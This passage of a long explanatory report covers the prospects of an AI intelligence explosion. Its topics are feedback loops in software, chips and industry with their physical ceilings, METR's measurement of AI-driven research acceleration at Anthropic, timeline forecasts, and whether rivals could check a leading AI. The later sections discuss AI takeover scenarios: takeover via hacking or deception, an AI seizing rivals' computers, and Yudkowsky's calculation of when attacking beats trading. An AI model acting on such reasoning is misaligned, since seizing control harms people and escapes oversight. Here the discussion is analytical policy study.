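Some arithmetic helps explain the 60%. The simulation assumes that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and chips the other half, so three years of overall progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. If software improves eight times as fast for a year, that produces four years of overall progress. An explosion with the central speed-up will therefore pass three years unless it fades quickly. To pass ten, software has to improve more than 20 times as fast on average for a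 whole year.

Davidson also tested the reviewers' objection by raising the limit on gains beyond the brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years' progress within four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. The narrow range therefore mainly understates the chance of the most extreme outcomes.

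In another version, AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over completely. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from about one in five to 32%, mainly because this version starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling. That is much more worrying, though Davidson and Houlden still call such an explosion "somewhat unlikely".

Three years of AI progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. An intelligence explosion would add a gain of that size to AI that already matched the best human researchers.

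### Better chips and more of them

AI could also increase the supply of compute by designing better chips or using robots to build more. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares these two loops with the software loop.

| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
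| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 5 factors of ten |

The slowest loop is also the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials don't run short. If the robots also improve their own design, output more than doubles. In software, however, doubling research effort may less than double efficiency. Forethought estimates a 90% chance that the three loops together would eventually accelerate, if regulation or war doesn't stop them.

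Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) explains the ceilings. The software figure uses the same comparison with the brain, but assumes the first AI researchers will take ten times as much compute to train.

For chip design, the ceiling comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physics requires to erase a bit of information. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. If each calculation erases about ten bits, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, so the limit is about 3 million times higher. Current kinds of chip could improve only about 200-fold, so most of this gain would need a new kind. A computer that never erased information could in principle go beyond the limit.

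Energy limits how far chip production can grow. Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Together, these increases would give AI 300,000 times as much power. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would allow a further billionfold increase.

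These ceilings are too high to matter much in the next decade. Multiplying chip production by 100,000 takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years at one doubling a year. According to *The industrial explosion*, chips' performance per dollar now doubles about every two years. If their energy efficiency improved at the same pace, reaching Landauer's limit would take more than 40 years. AI might greatly shorten these times, but it would first have to speed up factories and power stations.

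### Power, factories and minerals

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while world demand grew by 3%, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres' use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. The world used 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres took about 1.7%. Without new power stations, they could use at most 58 times as much as they did in 2025, even if nobody else used any electricity.

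Companies can't expand this supply quickly. A data centre can be running in two to three years, but the energy system needs longer, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the bottlenecks on a scale of two to six years. They include gas turbines, transformers, transmission lines, grid connections, memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins chips together.

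Chip factories are also slow to build. In June 2026, C.C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said that demand had "outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). TSMC announced another factory for advanced chips that October, but production will not start until the first half of 2028 (Evertiq, 2026, *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan*). TSMC is also converting some existing production lines to the newer process, which avoids building a new factory but reduces its output of older chips.

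Robots could eventually do the building, but there are few now. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gear, limits the output of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Manufacturers need new factories before production can grow much faster than the present trend.

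Suppose AI could do all human work, including running robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), the physicist Damon Binder uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to work out how fast such an economy could grow. Binder finds that output could double about once a year with existing production methods, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The first doublings would be slower because the economy would start with few robots and machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again.

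Better technology could remove much of this delay. A power system can't supply the energy for a copy of itself until it has generated as much energy as it took to build. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* estimates that this takes about 1.6 years for solar power built with current methods, so a solar-powered economy can't double in less than about 13 months. Most of a solar panel's mass is there to make it last for decades. Thin panels designed to last one year, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could take about ten days to generate the energy used to build the whole system. With factories and construction delays included, the shortest doubling time is about 16 days.

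But the 16-day figure is a limit set by energy alone, not a forecast for the economy. The design needs abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Chips and robots have longer supply chains than solar panels and may take longer to multiply.

Minerals would run short much later. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power. Building this solar power system at 100 terawatts would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, though companies could extract iodine from seawater and other designs might not need caesium. Tin would run short near 1,000 terawatts, almost six doublings from today. Binder expects cheap oil to run out sooner, once the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that switched to solar, batteries and nuclear power would then double about every two years at today's costs.

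All of this assumes that AI can take over physical work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it plausible that automated research could quickly make AI far better than human experts. But it questions whether a huge supply of these AIs would be enough to build radically new physical technology within a couple of years. Software could therefore go through a hard take-off while factories changed much more slowly.

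### Six ceilings and four phases

The estimates so far measure effective compute, which may keep growing after some abilities stop improving. Ord points out that even with unlimited effective compute, AI might not get much better at work that nobody can score automatically.

Ord lists six ceilings that could stop AI from becoming more capable:

1. **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict some chaotic events.
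2. **Intelligence per unit of resources.** The solar system has only one star, and reaching others would take a long time.
3. **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
4. **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other program running on the same chips.
5. **Training data.** Existing records leave out much of what people know, especially skills that are hard to put into words.
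6. **The starting system.** The first AI in the loop may have weaknesses that stop progress before any of the other limits matter.

An intelligence explosion could end far below the first of these ceilings. Forecasts often assume that it stops only there, and then treat the resulting AI as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Different explosions could end at different levels, for example if one project started with a better type of algorithm.

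Generation time, the length of one turn of the loop, also limits speed. It ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model to months for better training methods and decades for new chipmaking machines. Ord doubts that the fastest loops could go far alone. An AI that rewrites only the software around its model will probably soon run out of improvements.

With both a minimum generation time and a ceiling, Ord expects four phases:

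- **Human-speed growth.** People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a steady rate.
- **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate rises.
- **Fast exponential growth.** The generation time can't fall any further. Capability still grows very quickly, but the growth rate stops rising.
- **Levelling off.** Growth slows as capability approaches the ceiling.

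Suppose each turn of the loop doubles AI's efficiency and takes people six months, so efficiency grows fourfold a year. If automation then cuts the time to one month, efficiency grows about 4,000-fold a year. This growth could last for about 40 turns, or more than three years, if the ceiling is 12 factors of ten away, but only about ten months if it is three factors of ten away. The example leaves out the gradual decline in gains per turn near the ceiling.

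Ord's phases depend on each turn bringing a similar percentage gain, and nobody can know in advance whether it will. If the gains shrink early, growth may level off before it becomes very fast.

### Limits within months and limits after years

A software-driven explosion runs on chips that already exist and have electricity, so power stations and chip factories can't limit it in its first few months. They only limit how many chips a company can add. Suppose AI takes over all of a company's research on the day TSMC announces a factory, and the factory starts production 15 months later. If software improves eight times as fast as before, the company makes ten years' worth of software progress before the factory produces its first chip.

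Several things could limit the gains within months: the fixed number of chips for experiments, the time it takes to train each model, a shortage of data in some fields, and a low ceiling on how much software can improve. New power supplies and factories matter after two years or more, unless AI finds much faster ways to build them. At one doubling a year, minerals other than oil would become a serious constraint after several years, and the physical limits of computing after decades.

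Forethought describes three ways these loops could combine. In the gradual scenario, software and chip design can't sustain acceleration, so acceleration depends on building more factories, and progress starts at about its recent pace. In the bumpy scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and progress accelerates again only after more chips and factories are built. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories much faster before its own progress stalls.

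Governments and rivals would have time to respond after a sudden jump in the bumpy scenario, but very little in the rapid one. Even in the bumpy scenario, a thousandfold gain in software might already be enough to do serious damage. Which scenario is more likely depends mostly on the software ceiling, which is the least certain of these estimates.

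## How fast is AI research speeding up, and what do forecasters expect?

Models of an intelligence explosion depend on guesses about how much AI will speed up AI research. In November 2026, outsiders got their first detailed measurements from inside the leading companies. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and AI was probably the main reason.

The central finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a doubled pace of progress. That means two years of progress in one, which is too slow to be a hard take-off, but a hard take-off would probably pass through a stage like this.

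### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

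The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on unpublished evidence, is "about twice", and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

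When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

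The team also looked for bottlenecks and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This bears directly on the claim that shortages of compute or time will stop a self-improving loop early. Unfortunately, outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

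Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to report any removals. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers go faster. The case may be stronger than the published evidence suggests, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

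The finding also covers only "well-specified tasks", which have clear answers that a test can mark. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out this qualification and described Anthropic as developing its AI systems twice as quickly. If progress on tasks that are hard to score has not sped up, the people who still do them could hold the research back.

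### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed unnoticed

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress crosses this threshold when it is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In April 2026, Anthropic put its speed-up from AI at "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August, its public risk report described the speed-up as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of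 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Even with all the internal data, Anthropic and METR could not agree on whether the pace had doubled by July. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance. The four-month delay before the public learned of the disagreement, in November, is more worrying. Such a delay is tolerable when the pace doubles in a year, but if the pace doubled every month, it would rise sixteenfold in that time.

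### Was it AI, or something else?

Anthropic's sudden doubling in the pace of progress has a precedent. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, across all developers, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speed-up.

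In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's acceleration may be a delayed version of the 2024 break. That break came mainly from OpenAI, whose models led the field at the time. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024 but one of similar size in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again after reasoning models first doubled it, some company should now be going four times as fast as in 2023. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic have each doubled their pace once.

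This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR acknowledges that other factors mattered in late 2025. It explains less well why progress was still fast a year later, which is what METR's 80% refers to. METR's reasons for the 80% are redacted, so outsiders have little to weigh against nostalgebraist's argument.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the idea that a new training method can change the trend by itself. Epoch fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit those three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This pattern suggests that a company speeds up once, when it changes method, and then continues at a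 steady new pace.

A single large model could also make a trend look steeper. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader replotted METR's data and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump alone does not fit, because the unreleased models that METR included kept improving quickly afterwards. The difference matters for forecasts because treating a one-time jump as part of a steeper trend would overstate future progress.

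Totals across companies can mislead in a similar way. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and then at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total accelerated because Anthropic made up a growing share of it.

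Another widely quoted measure is the length of task that AI can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In its examples, Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, a model a year later could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and one a year after that could complete 12-hour tasks. These examples do not show an acceleration, because task length grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second.

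### Seven times faster at predicting text

OpenAI published a very different measure on 22 November. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, before training it to solve problems or act as an assistant. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that later methods mostly harness it. He thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

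*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines OpenAI's tests of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the number of equally likely options the model was in effect choosing between fell by 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would have predicted a slowdown.

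OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI is widely said to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used a backlog of human ideas on computers it already had.

A rough calculation shows that the backlog could be large enough:

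1. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.09 in total.
2. If OpenAI made no progress for two of those four years, its normal pace was about 0.045 a year.
3. Two years' backlog would then be worth about 0.09, and nine months of normal progress another 0.03.
4. The total is 0.12, about the same as the steeper trend gives for the nine months from February to November.

This assumes that progress stopped completely and that all of the missing progress then arrived within nine months, so it is close to the best case for gw's explanation. Still, it shows that the sevenfold figure could arise without any help from AI. The explanation can be tested, because if it is right, the pace will drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

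A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that AI is becoming capable seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his own company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two broad indices of capability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

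Pachocki and Kaplan both want measures that would help companies agree when to slow down. Pachocki proposes that each company set limits based partly on loss, and cross them only when it can understand and monitor its AI well enough. Such a limit would count progress from any source, so companies could apply it without first settling whether AI caused the acceleration.

### How much faster are the researchers?

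If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has four steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more compute. If AI speeds up only the software part, that part has to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
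2. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour.
3. Labour must therefore have become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of 2 to 3.
4. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help each month. Cotra's estimate for today is about 10 times.

A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Cotra thinks hiring could not have achieved this, because ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work as one. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports can be unreliable. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

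The second step assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers and chips. If it were 0.5, with researchers and chips weighted equally, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. So if AI has made software research 2.5 times as fast with little extra compute for experiments, compute is a weaker bottleneck than the most pessimistic estimates imply. This evidence depends on METR's uncertain judgement of how much of the acceleration AI caused.

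Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research also involves reading, thinking and planning experiments, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the standard formula gives a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8 times.

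Kwa found that the overall gain in research hardly depends on whether code can substitute for other work. If it cannot, researchers would spend most of the time they saved on other things, and the company would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding more than 20 times as fast. If code substitutes easily, researchers would code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up per hour would produce the same amount of code.

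The larger uncertainty is how useful the extra code is. AI tends to write more lines for the same job, and when code is easy to produce, people are tempted to build things that hardly matter. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Adjusting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate from 2.8 to about 2.1. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that the amount of useful code had grown only about 2.5 times, which would make research about 1.6 times as fast. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

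Cotra's tenfold and Kwa's 2.5-fold are both estimates of how much faster Anthropic's researchers work. If Cotra's first two steps start from 2.5 instead, and software and compute contribute equally to progress, overall progress is only about 1.3 times as fast. That is at the bottom of the range that would not surprise METR. Part of the gap may be real, since Kwa's data cover only coding and end in June. The rest could mean that factors other than AI explain more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

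### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. So far, the evidence shows only that the pace has roughly doubled once. The table starts from that doubled pace and compares three ways it could continue, measuring progress in years at the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | Progress after six months | Time needed for ten years' progress |
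|---|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old rate | 1.0 years | 5 years |
| It doubles every year | 1.2 years | 26 months |
| It doubles every six months | 1.4 years | 18 months |

After six months, the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart, because METR's interval for the current pace runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Even in the fastest case, there is only about four years' progress in the first year. For Cotra's extrapolation to hold, either that much progress has to be enough for superintelligence or the doublings have to get shorter.

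*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) made the sceptical case six weeks before METR's report. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that each step forward takes exponentially more resources, that good ideas get harder to find, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

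Naam also wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report weakens that point, because public data in September left out the unreleased models that show the acceleration most clearly. It weakens the rest of his argument less, because AI can make research twice as fast even if r, the returns to research effort, is below 1. In that case the gains would fade unless companies kept adding people and chips. Anthropic was adding both, so a faster pace there cannot show that the loop would accelerate by itself.

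Estimates also differ on how far the loop falls short. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 9% against the 15% needed, which implies that the loop has to become only about 1.7 times stronger, far less than Naam's 5 to 10 times. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could prove him wrong.

### What the forecasts are about

METR's report prompted several people to bring their forecasts forward, but they were often forecasting different events.

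The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence. It forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of their scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had previously given a 50% chance of such a researcher before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

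The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. After that, he expects so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

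Paul Christiano told Patel that AI is on course for very rapid progress and that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The forecast is striking because Christiano is the best-known defender of gradual take-offs, but his 2018 argument was that weaker AI would transform the world first, and a gradual rise can still be very fast.

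Before METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that AI research would happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). He called this a reluctant view.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. On 25 November, Digg reported that Legg provisionally estimated a 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028. Two days later, in a debate hosted by Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

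| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Potential takeover by AIs | Within 6 to 12 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Legg | AI with typical human thinking abilities | 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
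| Clark | AI research with no human involvement | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An explosion that produces AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

### Disagreements about dates and about speed

Some of these people disagree only about timing. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project forecast the same milestone, and both expect much broader superhuman AI soon after it. Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, so the two forecasts may be less than a year apart. He also cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

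Naam disagrees with them about what would happen after AI research is automated. He doubts that even full automation would cause a runaway explosion, so he could accept a date of 2027 for automated researchers and still reject the forecast of superintelligence soon afterwards. If he is right, research would speed up when AI took it over, then settle at a new pace or slow down.

Patel and Erdil disagree on both questions, but by less than their dates of 2030 and 2040 suggest. If full automation includes building and manual work, it could come years after AI outperforms every expert at desk work, because robots and factories take time to build. It is fairer to compare Patel's expectation of expert-level AI in every field by 2030 with the 20% chance Erdil gives to an explosion producing it before 2029. These forecasts are still far apart, partly because the two disagree about how much progress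 automated research can produce in a year.

Legg's forecast is weak evidence for or against a take-off. An AI with typical human abilities might be no better at research than most people, and a superhuman AI researcher might still lack some ordinary skills, because AI abilities have developed so unevenly.

Christiano's date is the earliest in the table, even though a takeover sounds like the last step. An AI could seize control without being better than every expert, if it were good enough at a few things such as hacking or deception. So someone who forecasts a late intelligence explosion may still expect danger before then.

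All these dates could change again quickly. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their forecasts months before METR reported. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier by a year or more after a single report, and nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine most of that report's evidence. If Anthropic's pace settles at twice the old rate, as nostalgebraist's explanation implies, many of those changes will prove too large. A second doubling within the next year would be much harder to explain without AI.

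## What would keep many agents in balance?

The fourth claim is that rivals cannot keep up with a leader or stop it. In 2015, Altman and Musk hoped instead for a balance of many agents, in which no AI system, company or country could overpower the others combined. Several forces could maintain such a balance, but most work only while the agents are similar in strength and have time to act.

The agents could be AI systems, the companies that run them or the states that govern those companies. A balance at one level doesn't guarantee one at another. Five equally strong companies in one country may check one another while their government has no equal abroad. AI chips are already mostly in one country. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Conversely, two evenly matched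 states might each rely on a single AI system that nobody at home could overrule.

Counting AI systems is especially misleading because a million agents may be copies of three models from three companies. Even if AI systems kept one another in check, they might have no reason to protect people.

### What holds the strongest back

Weaker agents can combine against a stronger one. Suppose one agent is five times as strong as each of nine others. Together they outmatch it by nine to five, but they lose if poor coordination wastes half their strength. The leader may also defeat them one at a time. If it absorbs the full strength of two before the rest respond, it is level with the remaining seven, and after a third it is ahead by eight to six. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how one AI might come to control everything, makes a similar point about policing, that the threat of punishment may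 not deter an aggressor that can quickly seize enough to defend itself.

Trade gives the leader a reason not to attack. According to the essay, strong people don't simply take everything from weak ones, because conquest is expensive and the most valuable resource is often the other person. A conqueror who takes a farmer's land doesn't get the farmer's skill. An AI that seized a rival's computers, however, could fill them with copies of itself and use them just as well as the rival did. Potential victims could respond by designing their hardware or software to become useless if captured.

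Agents might also negotiate a surrender. If the weaker of two AIs holds 30% of their combined resources, the stronger one might agree to devote up to 30% of the total to the weaker one's goals. This would avoid a war but turn two agents into one, so a series of such deals could end the balance.

Ideas also spread between competitors. A laboratory that hides its methods may still leak enough for others to copy, and rivals who know that something works can often reproduce it faster than the leader finds the next advance. The leader may also make the most money by renting out its AI, which rivals can then use to build their own. Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, although the best often want to join the most successful project, which helps the leader. Job changes would matter less once AI did most of the research, because AI systems can't leave for a competitor.

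Each company also depends on chips and power that others control, and a supplier can refuse to sell to a customer that becomes a threat. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. But a chipmaker can withhold only future chips, and a software-driven intelligence explosion runs on chips that the leader already has. Cutting off the leader's electricity would work much faster, if whoever controls the grid were willing.

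Finally, governments can restrict a company, break it up or take it over. In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would let a company with a lead in digital workers stay in private hands. Nationalising the leading company would protect other companies from it, but might give one state a large lead over other states. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who expect this may strike first.

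### Would a self-improving AI need to share?

Robin Hanson expected many agents to stay close together because of how tools improve. He imagined UberTool, a company that keeps its inventions secret, uses them to make better ones, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The closest attempt he knew of was by Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

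Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. New technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then settle on common standards. After that, groups that specialise and share improvements usually beat those who start from scratch alone. He expected a competitor to get far ahead mainly where quality depends on a few crucial choices, where earlier wins make later ones easier, or where resources are easy to grab. Leaks, common standards, antitrust law and the need for one another's products narrow the gap between competitors.

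Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a self-improving system need not trade:

1. AIs with different designs store what they learn in incompatible forms. Even two AIs running the same code would develop different internal languages if each formed its own concept of an apple.
2. An AI can change its own code far more easily than it can adapt the change for an AI with a different design.
3. An AI able to understand and adapt another's improvements could already do AI research, so a hard take-off might begin before such exchanges became common.
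4. Improvements therefore tend to stay with the AI that makes them, and so does the compound growth they produce.

Hanson answered that researchers neglect compatibility because they care more about writing papers than about building real systems, while commercial software developers try much harder to follow standards. He also thought AI would need to inherit large parts of human knowledge, which no single project could recreate.

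Events since 2008 mostly favour Hanson on sharing. Yudkowsky pointed out that year that nobody could buy learned knowledge and plug it into a new AI. Today anyone can download an open-weight model, whose learned parameters are public, and build on it. Leading language models also share a basic design and can exchange findings in ordinary language. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much as Hanson expected. But he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and training on text comes fairly close to that.

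A leader may be able to share its technology without having a reason to. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that gains 10 units of value if it shares its technology and trades, and 1,000 if it takes over the universe. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, attacking is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above 1%. If failure leaves it with a loss of 1,000, the chance has to be above 50.5%. With these numbers, the threat of punishment deters an attack far more than the prospect of trade does, and that threat requires rivals strong enough to carry it out.

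Hanson objected that anyone can describe a new technology as a winner-takes-all war, and that believing the description can make it true. If one powerful group expects total war, the others may have to prepare for it. He wanted a separate reason to think AI would be worse in this respect than earlier technologies. Yudkowsky's answer distinguished three ways in which a technology might develop:

- **Smoothly.** Nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate, even if everyone keeps secrets.
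- **Steeply.** One participant pulls ahead through compound growth if they keep secrets, but nobody does if they share.
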